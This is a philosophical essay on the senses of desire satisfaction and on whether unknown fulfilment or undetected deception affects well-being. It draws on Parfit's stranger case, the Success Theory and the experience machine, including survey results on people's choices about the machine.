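# Satisfied Desires, Feelings of Satisfaction and the Incentive to Deceive

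## What it means for a desire to be satisfied

Desire satisfaction is a central idea in the philosophy of well-being and in welfare economics, and it comes up wherever one party tries to give another what they want. The phrase has two senses. In the first, a desire is satisfied when the world comes to be as the person wants it. In the second, the person is satisfied when she believes she has what she wanted, feels content about it, or says so when asked. The two usually occur together, so people use one word for both. When only one occurs, the distinction affects whether an event that someone never hears about can do her any good, and what to expect from a worker or a machine whose success depends on another person's approval.

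### The object of a desire

On most philosophical accounts, every desire is a desire for some state of affairs. Someone who wants tea, for example, wants to drink some tea. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a rival view holds that the desire is simply for the tea, as everyday talk suggests. An advantage of this view is that it lets animals have desires without grasping anything as complicated as a proposition. The usual reply is that "tea" leaves too much open. If Nora wants tea, she might want to have a cup in front of her or to drink one, and she might want it soon or just someday. If only drinking a cup soon would satisfy her desire, then that is what she wants, even if she would never say it so precisely.

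A desire with an object of this kind has a condition of success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* compares it with the condition for belief: a belief is true if and only if the world is as the person believes it to be, and a desire is satisfied if and only if the world comes to be as the person desires. Philosophers call this difference "direction of fit" (beliefs should match the world, while desires require the world to match them) and still disagree about what the metaphor means. Under this condition, a desire can be satisfied whatever the person knows or feels, unless the desire is about that.

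Suppose Ana lives abroad and wants the orchard her late mother left to be kept alive. She pays a caretaker, who sends her photographs. The object of Ana's desire is that the orchard be alive. She may also want to know how the trees are doing and to stop worrying about them, but these are further desires with their own objects. A good photograph might end her worry without helping to keep the trees alive.

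As with most desires, it isn't always clear what would satisfy Ana's. Nora would protest if her tea turned out to be stale or laced with arsenic, even though she would have drunk a cup of tea. Ana might likewise protest if the caretaker had quietly replaced her mother's trees with new ones. I will set such cases aside and assume that the orchard is either plainly alive or plainly dead.

### Four things called satisfaction

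In ordinary speech, "satisfaction" can mean at least four things. *Fulfilment* means that the desired state of affairs exists, whether or not the person knows or feels anything; Ana's desire is fulfilled as long as the orchard lives. *Believed fulfilment* is her belief, true or false, that it lives. *Felt satisfaction* is the pleasure or contentment she may feel when she believes it is alive. *Reported satisfaction* is what she says or signals about how well the caretaker has met her wishes, such as a remark on the telephone, a rating out of five, or a choice of this caretaker over another.

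Part of this division goes back to the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, from whom Joel Feinberg borrows it in *Harm and Self-Interest*, an essay on what it is to harm someone. Ross distinguished the fulfilment of a want, which is the coming into existence of the thing wanted, from its satisfaction, the contentment the person normally feels on believing that this has happened. People can get what they wanted and find it disappointing, sometimes because the desire was rash. In other cases the desire holds up on reflection, but the person feels only fatigue or blankness when it is fulfilled. A false belief that the want has been fulfilled is enough to produce contentment. Loss and distress can also occur separately. A person of stoic temperament may lose what she wanted without distress, and another may be miserable over a loss that never took place.

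Each of the four can occur without the other three. If the trees are thriving but the photographs have stopped, and Ana has no view about the orchard, no feeling about it and nobody to discuss it with, then there is only fulfilment. If the trees are dead but old photographs have convinced her otherwise, and she is too worn out to take any pleasure in them and mentions them to no one, then there is only believed fulfilment.

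Felt satisfaction without a satisfied desire is a little harder to describe. Feinberg points out that drugs and hypnosis can induce pleasant states that resemble satisfaction but have no connection with any prior want. A sedative might give Ana the same contentment that a good photograph usually gives her, while the trees are dead and she has no opinion about them. One could refuse to call this satisfaction *of her desire*, since the desire played no part in producing it. But the feeling would be the same, so an instrument that registered only the feeling could not distinguish the two cases.

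Of all these, a person's report can most easily differ from whether the desire was satisfied, because people have reasons for what they say besides its being true. Ana may know that the trees are dead, feel wretched about it, and tell the caretaker that everything is fine because he is old and did his best. In *Face Culture and Prosocial Value Conflict*, children gave their opinion of a bad painting. When the artist was present and hoping for praise, 75.3% of them told a white lie, compared with 17.2% when the artist was absent and supposedly indifferent. In *I Like the Food You Made!*, 455 participants chose between telling a cook the blunt truth and telling a kind lie. Overall, 46% preferred the lie, with 38% choosing it if the cook could take failure well and 55% if the cook could not. The cook was only described to them, so these percentages measure a preference about lying rather than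 how often people lie. Still, both studies concern opinions of someone else's work, which is also what Ana gives the caretaker.

Feinberg denies that people want things only for the feeling of satisfaction, as if the orchard were just Ana's way of getting that feeling. He argues that people feel satisfied because they think their desires are fulfilled, so if they valued the objects of their desires only as a means to the feeling, it could never come. This is too strong as a general claim, since someone can want a hot bath purely for the feeling and enjoy it very much. The argument is better for cases like Ana's, because her contentment is about the trees being alive and would make little sense if she did not care about them. Feinberg also thought most people would agree that the important thing is to get what they want, even if it brings no joy. He qualified this claim after Derek Parfit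 pointed out that it is much less clear when a person confidently expects fulfilment to bring actual disappointment.

### The six cases

Two of the four, fulfilment and believed fulfilment, form a grid. The orchard is either alive or dead, and Ana believes it is alive, believes it is dead, or has no opinion.

| | The orchard is alive | The orchard is dead |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana believes it is alive** | The photographs are recent and genuine. | The trees died, and the caretaker sends old photographs. |
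| **Ana believes it is dead** | A cousin has told her, wrongly, that blight killed the trees. | The caretaker has written to tell her about the blight. |
| **Ana has no opinion** | The post has failed, and the caretaker goes on tending the trees. | The post has failed, and the trees died over the winter. |

Whether Ana's desire is fulfilled depends only on the column, and whether she believes it is fulfilled depends only on the row. Neither determines what she feels or says. Distinguishing just whether she feels satisfied and whether she reports satisfaction turns the six cases into twenty-four, some of them odd but all of them possible.

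In all six cases, Ana wants the orchard to be alive, even in the bottom row, where she may not think of it for weeks. Philosophers call a desire that persists while playing no active part in someone's mind a standing desire. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Ben spends two or three months wanting new skates, and for most of that time the desire is at the back of his mind.

### What is good for a person

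How much any of this matters to Ana depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it, which philosophers call well-being or welfare. Being good for someone is different from being good in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting.

The question is also about what is good in itself for someone, rather than what is useful to her. Chris Heathwood (2006) gives a test for this in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*. If two lives are exactly the same except that some state of affairs obtains in only one of them, and that life is better for the person, then the state of affairs is intrinsically good for her. Whether it is good for her all things considered also depends on everything that would follow from it. A thirsty man who wants to drink from a polluted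 river may get something intrinsically good by drinking and still be much worse off, because he is sick for days afterwards.

In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Derek Parfit (1984) sorted theories of what is best for someone into three kinds, and his classification has become standard. According to hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is her happiest one, which hedonists usually understand as the life with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that would best fulfil her desires throughout. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them.

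Desire theories usually come with two refinements, one of which concerns which desires count. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a handbook chapter, Chris Heathwood imagines a woman who wants snow in the mountains only so that the skiing will be good on her trip. It snows, but she has had to cancel, so the snow doesn't benefit her. Most desire theorists conclude that only intrinsic desires matter, meaning desires for a thing for its own sake, and her desire for snow was merely instrumental, a desire for a means. Heathwood notes that philosophers tend to accept this restriction uncritically, and he offers a case that challenges it. A father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card seems to benefit when he sees them, though he may want them only for what they lead to. Many desires are both intrinsic and instrumental. Ana wants the orchard alive for its own sake, and would still want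 this if the fruit were worthless, but she might also hope to sell some of the fruit.

The other refinement concerns strength, since nearly all desire theorists hold that fulfilling a stronger desire benefits a person more. On the most common account, the stronger of two desires is the one the person would act on if she thought she could fulfil only one of them, other things being equal. This is not quite right, because a parent who is half asleep is slower to act for a child's good without wanting it any less. Other accounts measure strength by how much pleasure the person would feel if the desire seemed to be fulfilled, or by how good its object seems to her.

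Parfit's three kinds of theory do not correspond exactly to the two senses of satisfaction, so a second division is useful. On a *mental-state theory*, how well off someone is depends only on her states of mind. On a *state-of-the-world theory*, facts outside her mind can also make a difference. Hedonism in its usual forms is a mental-state theory. Most objective-list theories are state-of-the-world theories, because their lists include something, such as knowledge, that requires more than a state of mind. Desire theories can be of either kind. Parfit's "Success Theory" counts all of a person's preferences about her own life, including preferences about facts she may never learn. His "Preference-Hedonism" is a mental-state theory, because it counts only preferences about features of her life that she can detect by introspection. Heathwood also defends a mental-state theory, on which welfare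 consists in believing that one is getting what one wants. The simplest desire theory counts all of a person's desires, even the wish that a stranger recover from an illness, and Parfit thought it was mistaken for that reason.

### One word, two measurements

On the standard forms of the desire theory, as Heathwood describes them in the handbook, a desire is fulfilled if and only if the desired state of affairs occurs. The person need not know about it or feel fulfilled. Economists inherited a similar sense. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so they came to treat well-being as the satisfaction of preferences, which they could infer from people's choices. In their usage, "preference satisfaction" means getting what one prefers, whether or not one is pleased about it.

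Psychologists and government statisticians use "satisfaction" in a different sense when they speak of "life satisfaction", which they usually measure by asking people. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that sets statistical standards for its mostly wealthy members, recommends always using the wording "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer with a number from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries put a life-satisfaction question to nationally representative samples of households, according to the OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025).

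The life satisfaction question uses "satisfied" in several senses. Its preamble, printed in full in the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), says that it asks how satisfied people *feel*. But the notes for interviewers explain that the aim is a cognitive evaluation of the person's life, not her current emotional state. Separate questions cover moods, such as how happy, worried or calm the person was yesterday. Michael Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* likewise treats life satisfaction as a judgement, and uses an example to show that it can differ greatly from how a person feels. A struggling painter made miserable by poverty and constant rejection may still judge that his life is going better than it would if he became an accountant.

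Plant argues that the theory that well-being *is* life satisfaction amounts to a desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole. But the two senses of satisfaction differ here, since a person can judge that her life matches her wishes for it when it does not. So the two theories agree only if the desire theory counts those wishes as satisfied whenever she judges that they are, whether or not she is right.

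The survey records a number that somebody gave to an interviewer or typed into a form, not the feeling or the judgement itself. The OECD finds that people give higher ratings on average by telephone than face to face, and that web answers tend to be lower than either, though perhaps not by much. Some of this may be a difference in who answers, but the presence of a listener probably matters too, given how people talk to cooks and painters. The OECD also advises against letting one member of a household answer for another. This is sensible for a question about someone's own view of her life, but it would be a strange rule for finding out whether an orchard is alive, since a neighbour who can see over the wall is a better source than Ana.

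An *optimizer* is any agent, human or machine, that selects whatever action scores highest on a given objective. A *measured objective* is one whose score comes from someone's belief or report, rather than from the facts that the belief or report is about. The caretaker has a measured objective if his pay depends on the rating Ana gives after looking at the photographs, but not if it depends on how many trees are alive.

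## Parfit's stranger and the wish that comes true unknown to me

When the post fails and the caretaker goes on tending the trees, Ana's desire is fulfilled, although she has no view about the orchard. Philosophers usually use a case of Derek Parfit's to discuss whether fulfilling a desire in this way can benefit anyone. In it, a traveller wishes a stranger well and never hears of her again. The case has become the standard objection to the simplest desire theory, which counts every desire.

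### How the case changed

The stranger first appears in Part Two of *Reasons and Persons*, long before the appendix on well-being that made the case famous. In the earlier passage, Parfit asks whether people have reason to fulfil desires they no longer have. Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if he still feels like swimming then. To show that other desires have no such condition, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions and her hopes and fears about achieving them. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again. He will later lose this desire, but he wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares by then.

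In the appendix, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He sympathizes with her and strongly wants her to be cured. They never meet again, and she later recovers without his knowing. On what he calls the Unrestricted Desire-Fulfilment Theory, her recovery makes his life go better. Parfit finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

This version has no train. Heathwood quoted it in 2006 as the case of "The Stranger on the Train" and explained in a note that the train came from the literature. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood later traced the train to Part Two and pointed out that Parfit had already used the ambitious stranger against the unrestricted theory in another appendix. James Griffin's *Well-Being* (1986), which Parfit had seen in manuscript, also has an ambitious stranger on a train.

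In the Part Two version, the traveller's desire lapses, so a desire theorist could dismiss the case by requiring that people still want a thing when it happens. The appendix version doesn't say whether the desire lasts. As Heathwood notes, one can add that it does, and then this reply is unavailable. A traveller who goes on hoping for years that the stranger got better is therefore a harder case for the theory.

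### The argument against the unrestricted theory

Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, states the unrestricted theory exactly in order to defend it. Every fulfilled desire adds its strength to the value of a person's life, and every frustrated desire subtracts its strength. If the person's desires have strengths *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the value of the life is

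*W* = *f*₁*s*₁ + *f*₂*s*₂ + …

where each *f* is +1 if the desire is fulfilled and −1 if it is not. The stranger's recovery changes one *f* from −1 to +1, so it makes the traveller's life better by twice the strength of his desire than it would have been if she had died of the disease.

The objection then runs as follows.

1. If someone wants something for its own sake and it happens, the wanting and the happening are together good in themselves for that person.
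2. The traveller wants the stranger to recover, for its own sake.
3. The stranger recovers.
4. So the traveller's wanting her to recover, together with her recovery, is good in itself for the traveller.
5. But this is not good in itself for the traveller.
6. So the unrestricted theory is false.

The first premise is the theory, the next two come from the story, and step 4 follows from them. A defender of the theory therefore has to deny step 5. Saying that the stranger might one day do the traveller a favour would not help, because the argument is about what is good in itself. Lukas fills in the story to make step 5 as attractive as possible: the desire is mild, the traveller soon forgets it, he never wants to learn what happened, and the cure comes after his death. But these additions also make it harder to tell why someone agrees that the traveller gains nothing, since they might be reacting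 to the forgetting or the death.

Heathwood quotes a simpler example from Shelly Kagan. A man who is fond of prime numbers hopes that the total number of atoms in the universe is prime, and it is. His desire is satisfied while he still has it. Kagan thinks it absurd to say that the man is better off for this, since the number of atoms has nothing to do with the quality of his life.

Griffin's general diagnosis was that people's desires "spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of the things people want can't plausibly affect their well-being. Heathwood calls this the problem of remote desires. Griffin did not think ignorance was the problem, because he allowed that someone cheated out of an inheritance he never expected is worse off without knowing it. He also saw that it doesn't help to count only the desires people would have if fully informed. A well-informed person can still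 want a stranger to succeed, and Leonardo's wish that humans should fly was well informed, though the Wright brothers fulfilled it only centuries later.

### Counting only desires about one's own life

Parfit's solution is the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about their own life. The traveller's desire is about the stranger's life, so fulfilling it does him no good. But someone who strongly wants not to be deceived is worse off if others deceive him, even if he never finds out.

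It is hard to say when a desire is about one's own life. A man might want his life to be one in which all his desires are fulfilled, whatever they are about. If that desire counted, the Success Theory would give the same results as the unrestricted theory. Parfit replies that the desire is not really about the man's own life, and compares the distinction he needs to the one between real changes and mere Cambridge changes. A thing undergoes a Cambridge change whenever what is true of it changes. If Parfit cuts his cheek while shaving, he undergoes a real change. Confucius undergoes a mere Cambridge change, becoming someone who lived on a planet where one more cheek would later be cut.

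Parfit then describes a parent in exile who cannot communicate with his children. In one version, the parent wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them without his ever hearing of it. According to the Success Theory, this is not bad for him, even if he says he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. In the other version, the parent worked hard to give his children the right education, good habits and psychological strength. One child's education makes him unemployable, another has a mental breakdown, and a third becomes a petty thief, partly because of mistakes the parent made. Here the theory implies that the outcome is bad for the parent, though he never learns of it, because one of his strongest desires was to be a successful parent.

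The comparison with Confucius cannot explain the difference between these versions. No news reaches the second parent either, so his children's later failures change him only in the way the shaving cut changes Confucius. The relevant difference seems to be that his own efforts helped cause what happened. If so, the Success Theory is mainly about what people try to do. Ana would be like the first parent if she merely hoped the orchard would live, and more like the second if she had worked for years to keep it alive.

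Lukas doubts that anyone can make the restriction precise. Suppose the traveller wants to live in a world where the stranger recovers. This looks like a desire about his own life, but anyone who thought the original desire irrelevant would think the same of this one. Parfit would say that the new desire isn't really about the traveller's life, as he says of the exile's desire. That is probably right, but so far it rests on examples rather than a definition.

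### Wishes that come true after death

Parfit argues that if a Success Theorist accepts that people can benefit from things they never learn of, she should also accept that they can benefit from things that happen after they die. On this theory, the exiled parent's children's failures are bad for him even though he doesn't know about them. His death would only mean that he could never find out, and whether he finds out is already irrelevant.

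Part Two has a similar case, in which one of Parfit's strongest desires is that Venice never be destroyed. If a flood destroys it after his death, this is not bad for him on the Success Theory, because the desire is not about his life. But if he had worked for fifty years to save the city, the flood would make it true that his life's work was in vain, and his life would have gone less well than people had believed. Parfit thinks both this claim and its denial are defensible, but he suspects that those who deny it assume that an event can't be bad for someone unless it affects the quality of his experience.

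Another reason for denying it is that by the time of the flood, nobody is left who has the desire. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, takes this to be the main puzzle about posthumous desires and treats it as separate from the question of what a desire is about. One answer, which Heathwood takes from Dale Dorsey, is that the benefit or harm belongs to the time when the person had the desire. On that view, the fifty years of work were going badly all along because of a flood that had not yet happened. This is strange, but it doesn't require the flood to change the past, since the flood only settles whether the earlier desire would be fulfilled.

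Theorists who count the desires of the dead must also decide how to treat desires that living people have lost. Parfit writes that when he was young he wanted most of all to be a poet, and that this desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it. He later lost the desire without coming to think less of poetry. It is hard to believe that he still had a strong reason to write poems. Lukas accepts that, on the unrestricted theory, lost desires still count. If a man used to want to retire to Florida with a strength of 10, and now wants to live elsewhere with a strength of 1, moving to Florida has a net value for him of 10 − 1 = 9. Lukas replies that no real man has only these two desires. He may now want cooler weather or to be near his family, and moving to Florida would frustrate those desires too. This makes the awkward result less common, but a strong enough past desire could still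 outweigh everything he wants now.

### Overvold's narrower test

In 1980, Mark Overvold proposed a restriction that rules out posthumous benefit, while addressing a problem about self-sacrifice. If whatever a well-informed person most wants to do is best for her, it seems nobody can knowingly and willingly act against her own interests. As Heathwood reports it, Overvold's solution was to count only desires whose objects can't obtain at a time when the person doesn't exist. Nora's desire to drink tea counts, since she can't drink anything without existing. The traveller's desire doesn't count, since the stranger could recover after the traveller has died, and neither does a desire that Venice still be standing.

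This test is clearer than "about one's own life", but it doesn't work much better. Barrett points out that it counts a person's desire to do her duty, because she has to exist to do it. Doing her duty could then count as good for her even when it requires a great sacrifice, the sort of case Overvold had set out to handle. The test also admits the reworded desire that Lukas used against Parfit. The traveller must be alive to be living in a world where the stranger recovers, so that desire counts as long as she recovers in his lifetime.

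### The supporter and the smuggled book

Sports fans are a problem for both restrictions. Many people want their team to win as intently as they want anything for themselves, and Heathwood thinks it implausible that a win does them no good merely because the desire isn't about them. An ordinary supporter does nothing to bring the win about, so it isn't the success of a project of hers, as it could be for the man who worked for Venice. Heathwood adds that any hedonist would count her pleasure in the victory, and that a desire theorist should likewise count the fulfilment of her desire.

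The example is persuasive partly because supporters normally find out who won. If the supporter is on a ship without a radio and dies before reaching port, her case looks much more like the stranger's. So her team's win is a poor example of a remote event that benefits someone, though still a good example of a benefit that has little to do with a person's own life.

Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, challenges the restriction with a desire that *is* about the person's own life. In his case of the Oppressed Author, a man works on a manuscript for years and wants nothing more than for others in his field to read it. He lives under a repressive regime, so he gives the manuscript to a confidant, who smuggles it out and publishes it abroad. Readers receive it very well, but the author doesn't find out. Forrester expects that people who deny that the stranger's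 recovery benefits the traveller will also deny that the author is well off. He concludes that the problem in both cases is that the person doesn't know the desire is fulfilled, not what the desire is about.

It is less clear that the author gains nothing from the book's success. He may be badly off overall, since he lives under a repressive regime and perhaps believes his work is lost, but the success could still make his life better. It helps to compare him with an author who also never hears what happened to his manuscript, but whose confidant burned it at the border. Many people would rather have the first author's life, and the Success Theory explains why. Someone who thinks the two lives are equally good has a reason to prefer Forrester's explanation.

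The table shows which events each view counts as good in themselves for the person concerned. On the view in the last column, a fulfilled desire benefits a person only if she is aware that it is fulfilled.

| Event | Unrestricted theory | Success Theory | Overvold's test | Awareness needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers, and the traveller never hears | Yes | No | No | No |
| The stranger recovers, and the traveller, still hoping, hears of it | Yes | No | No | Yes |
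| The team wins while its supporter watches | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The smuggled book succeeds, and its author never hears | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Venice survives its lifelong defender | Yes | Yes | No | No |

### Does hearing the news matter?

Hearing of the stranger's recovery should benefit the traveller if he otherwise gains nothing because he is unaware of it, but not if he gains nothing because his desire is about someone else. Forrester thinks hearing of it does benefit him, and says the same of the man who learns that the number of atoms is prime. Heathwood also favours the explanation that the traveller gains nothing because he is unaware, though on his own theory the traveller need only *believe* she has recovered. Barrett disagrees. Even if the traveller has kept his desire for many years and hears of the recovery when it happens, he doesn't seem to Barrett to be better off.

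The news would normally bring the traveller relief or pleasure as well as knowledge, and Forrester appeals to these feelings to support his view. But the feelings might be the whole benefit. A better test would be a case in which the traveller hears the news and still wants the stranger to be well, but feels nothing because he is exhausted. It is not obvious that he benefits in that case, so the more familiar version gives only limited support to the idea that awareness is what was missing.

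Barrett offers a new way of restricting desires by subject. He thinks a desire has a target as well as an object and a strength. The target is the person for whose sake one wants the thing. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. According to Barrett, only what people want for their own sake is good for them. The traveller wants the stranger to recover for *her* sake, so her recovery doesn't benefit him. People often want a child or partner to do well for their own sake as well as the other person's, which explains how they can benefit when it happens.

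One could object that the traveller might, for his own sake, want the stranger to recover. Barrett replies that this is odd unless the traveller felt some real connection with her, in which case it is less implausible that her recovery benefits him. Without such a connection, Barrett thinks the desire is merely pointless, like a desire to count blades of grass, and pointless desires are a problem for desire theories anyway. Another worry is that "for my own sake" just means "because it is good for me", which would make the theory circular. Barrett answers that a parent can want a grown child to be virtuous for the child's sake while believing that virtue will make the child worse off. This is a good reply, but the theory still depends on a notion of "sake" that Barrett thinks may have no further explanation.

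### Accepting that the recovery is a benefit

Lukas rejects all these restrictions. He thinks the unrestricted theory is attractive because it is broad enough to explain how a ruined reputation or a broken promise to the dead can be bad for people who never learn of it. Each restriction either fails to exclude some remote desires or gives up part of this advantage. So he accepts that the stranger's recovery is good for the traveller, and tries to explain why it seems not to be.

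Lukas begins with two reasons for thinking that the stranger's recovery can't be good for the traveller. One is that it has nothing to do with him. But on Lukas's theory, the good thing is that the traveller wants her to recover *and* she does, and this plainly has something to do with him. The other reason, from Kagan, is that a person just is a body and a mind, so a benefit to the person must make a difference to one of them, and an extra atom in a distant galaxy makes no difference to either. Lukas replies that well-being is a feature of a person's life, which includes more than the person. Someone might have children and a house while her exact duplicate, in an otherwise empty universe, had neither. They would have identical bodies and minds but very different lives. Lukas thinks that whether a person's desires are fulfilled is also part of her life, though he admits that he can't say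 exactly which relations are. This answers Kagan's argument but gives little positive reason to think that the number of atoms matters to anyone's life.

Lukas also considers Griffin's suggestion that only a person's central ends count, such as the prospering of her children. He imagines that the traveller makes the stranger's cure one of his central ends, says some encouraging things to her, and chokes to death while enrolling in medical school. Years later she remembers his words, comes out of a suicidal depression, takes her medicine and recovers. Lukas sees no reason to count her recovery as a benefit to the traveller if it wasn't one in the original case. But in this version the traveller's efforts succeeded, and anyone who thinks the survival of Venice matters to the man who worked for it will probably think this matters too.

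He thinks the recovery *seems* worthless because people have an enormous number of desires, most of them about themselves and their surroundings, such as to keep breathing, to be rid of an itch, or to have a less stuffy room. A single mild desire about a stranger hardly counts beside these. If the traveller's other desires had a combined strength of 10,000 and this one had a strength of 1, her recovery would make a difference of 2 to his life, which he could easily mistake for no difference.

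This doesn't explain the intuition very well. People easily see that relieving an itch is a benefit, though a tiny one, but they doubt that the stranger's recovery is a benefit at all. Yu (2022), in *Hidden Desires*, makes the difficulty worse by imagining a man who likes meeting strangers and forms a strong desire about the life of each one. He never sees any of them again, and all the desires are fulfilled. Because these desires are many and strong, Lukas has to say that the man benefits a great deal, but it still seems that he doesn't.

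Yu is sympathetic to Lukas and suggests an addition. People who care about something usually also want to know how it turned out, and this second desire is frustrated if they never hear. The man who meets strangers therefore has many frustrated desires as well as fulfilled ones, which could explain why he doesn't seem especially well off. But his desire to know is frustrated whether a stranger does well or badly, and it lowers the value of his life equally in both cases. On the unrestricted theory, a stranger's success therefore still makes his life better than the stranger's failure would, by twice the strength of his desire for that success. Yu's addition doesn't make this result more believable to someone who finds it incredible.

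## Being deceived and never finding out

When the trees have died and the caretaker keeps sending old photographs, Ana's desire is unfulfilled, though she believes it is fulfilled. This reverses the traveller's case, in which his wish came true without his knowing. Many people who doubt that the stranger's recovery did the traveller any good will still say that a woman is worse off if her friends are fooling her, even if she never finds out. It is hard to hold both views, because if facts a person never learns of can't help her, it is unclear why they could harm her.

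### The desire not to be deceived

Parfit uses the desire not to be deceived to separate the Success Theory from Preference-Hedonism. On the Success Theory, a man with this desire is worse off if others deceive him. On Preference-Hedonism, he is better off if he believes that nobody is deceiving him, whether or not this is true, since his state of mind is the same either way.

Preference-Hedonism can account for desires other than the desire for pleasure. Parfit takes from Griffin the example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. Euphoria would have been more pleasant, but on this theory thinking clearly was better for Freud because he preferred that state of mind. The desire not to be deceived is different, since nobody can tell by introspection whether it is fulfilled.

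Deception is also an unusually good test case for the view that nothing can be bad for someone without her knowing about it. Someone can know that people are lying to her about something, but once she learns what a particular lie is, it no longer deceives her. So if the view were true, no lie could be bad for her while it still deceived her, and only finding out would be bad for her.

Thomas Nagel's essay "Death" (1970) has a similar example, in which friends betray a man and ridicule him behind his back while being polite to his face. Nagel argues that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad, not the other way round. This explains well why the discovery hurts, but it doesn't settle whether the betrayal was bad *for the man* all along. News of a famine abroad also makes people unhappy because famines are bad, but they don't conclude that the famine was making their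 own lives worse before they heard about it.

Parfit asks whether deception is bad for people because they want not to be deceived, as a Success Theorist holds, or whether they want this because deception is bad for them, as an objective-list theorist holds. Both theorists can say that deception is bad for people who never find out.

### The businessman and the machine

Shelly Kagan's version of the deceived man, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, compares two lives that feel exactly the same to the businessman living them. In one, he is happy because his family loves him and his colleagues and community respect him. In the other, all of these people are deceiving him for their own gain. Hedonism implies that the two lives are equally good for him, but the first seems better.

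The comparison keeps his feelings fixed, but in the deceived life he also has false beliefs, his desires for love and respect are unfulfilled, and people are wronging him. To remove the wrongdoing, suppose Ana's caretaker sends honest photographs, but the post delays them for a year and they arrive after a frost has killed the trees. Ana dies content without hearing about the frost. The businessman seems worse off for being mistaken, but this is less obvious for Ana. That may be because an orchard matters less than a family, but part of the reaction to his case is probably disapproval of the people around him.

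Robert Nozick's experience machine also involves no deceivers. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines neuropsychologists who can stimulate a person's brain so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend while she floats in a tank. She chooses her experiences in advance and believes they are real once she is inside. Nozick asks whether readers would plug in for life, and expects them to refuse. His target was hedonism, but if the argument succeeds, it counts against every mental-state theory, since the machine could supply whatever experiences the theory values.

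Hawkins (2016), in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows.

1. If some mental-state theory is true, most people who consider the machine will want to plug in.
2. Most people who consider it don't want to plug in.
3. So no mental-state theory is true.

The first premise is doubtful, because people want things besides their own welfare. Hawkins would refuse the machine because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and she is fairly sure she would want to know this whether or not it was good for her. To set such desires aside, we would already have to know which desires concern a person's own welfare, which is part of what a theory of well-being is supposed to explain.

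Hawkins also points out that mental-state theories are false if life in the machine falls short of the best, even if it isn't bad. Someone could sensibly choose the machine over a life of poverty and pain and still think that a real life with the same pleasures would be better.

She therefore prefers a comparison adapted from Roger Crisp, in which nobody has to choose. Molly lives happily to the age of 100. Scientists attach her twin, Polly, to a machine just after birth, and Polly has exactly the same experiences as Molly and dies content. If Molly had the better life, mental-state theories are false. But it remains unclear what Polly lacks. When Molly visits Japan, Polly only has the experience of visiting, so her desire to go is unfulfilled and her belief that she went is false. Either could be what makes her life worse.

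### Choosing between reality and the machine

Nozick didn't test his prediction, but others have. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers gave each of his participants, first-year marketing and philosophy students, one scenario from a set that included Nozick's. Earlier, in 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine the reverse, that they had been living in a machine and could now leave. Some read that in reality they were in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

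De Brigard's reversal makes the machine the familiar option, so Weijers wrote a scenario meant to favour neither side. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. Participants said which life would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on others. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers 2019) reported two studies in which Americans recruited online considered a more enjoyable life in a machine for themselves. In one study's scenario, their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own.

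| Choice | Study | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Nozick's machine | Weijers | 79 students | 16% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up in prison | De Brigard | 24 students | 87% |
| Stay in the machine, or wake up rich in Monaco | De Brigard | About 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | Weijers | 77 students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | Rowland | 81 people online | 10% |
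| Enter a more enjoyable machine | Weijers | 140 people online | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | Weijers | 101 people online | 68% |

If people refuse to enter Nozick's machine because they value reality, those already inside should want to leave. Yet half of De Brigard's students said they wouldn't leave even for a life of luxury. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) still argues that risk aversion and status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are, may influence these choices. But De Brigard's original groups were tiny, and the only result the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, from students told that their real life was in prison, is what one would expect from anyone who cares about pleasure at all.

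Basil Smith proposed a different explanation in 2011. People who move between the machine and reality lose particular people and places, and wanting to keep these is not a bias. Weijers's online studies fit this explanation, because many more participants accepted the machine once their family and friends had gone. Weijers concludes that people matter more to us than reality does. However, the machine already offered simulated, improved versions of the people they loved. If participants stayed in reality for the sake of the real people, they cared about more than how these relationships felt. Because the question was about what would be best for *them*, this is evidence against mental-state theories.

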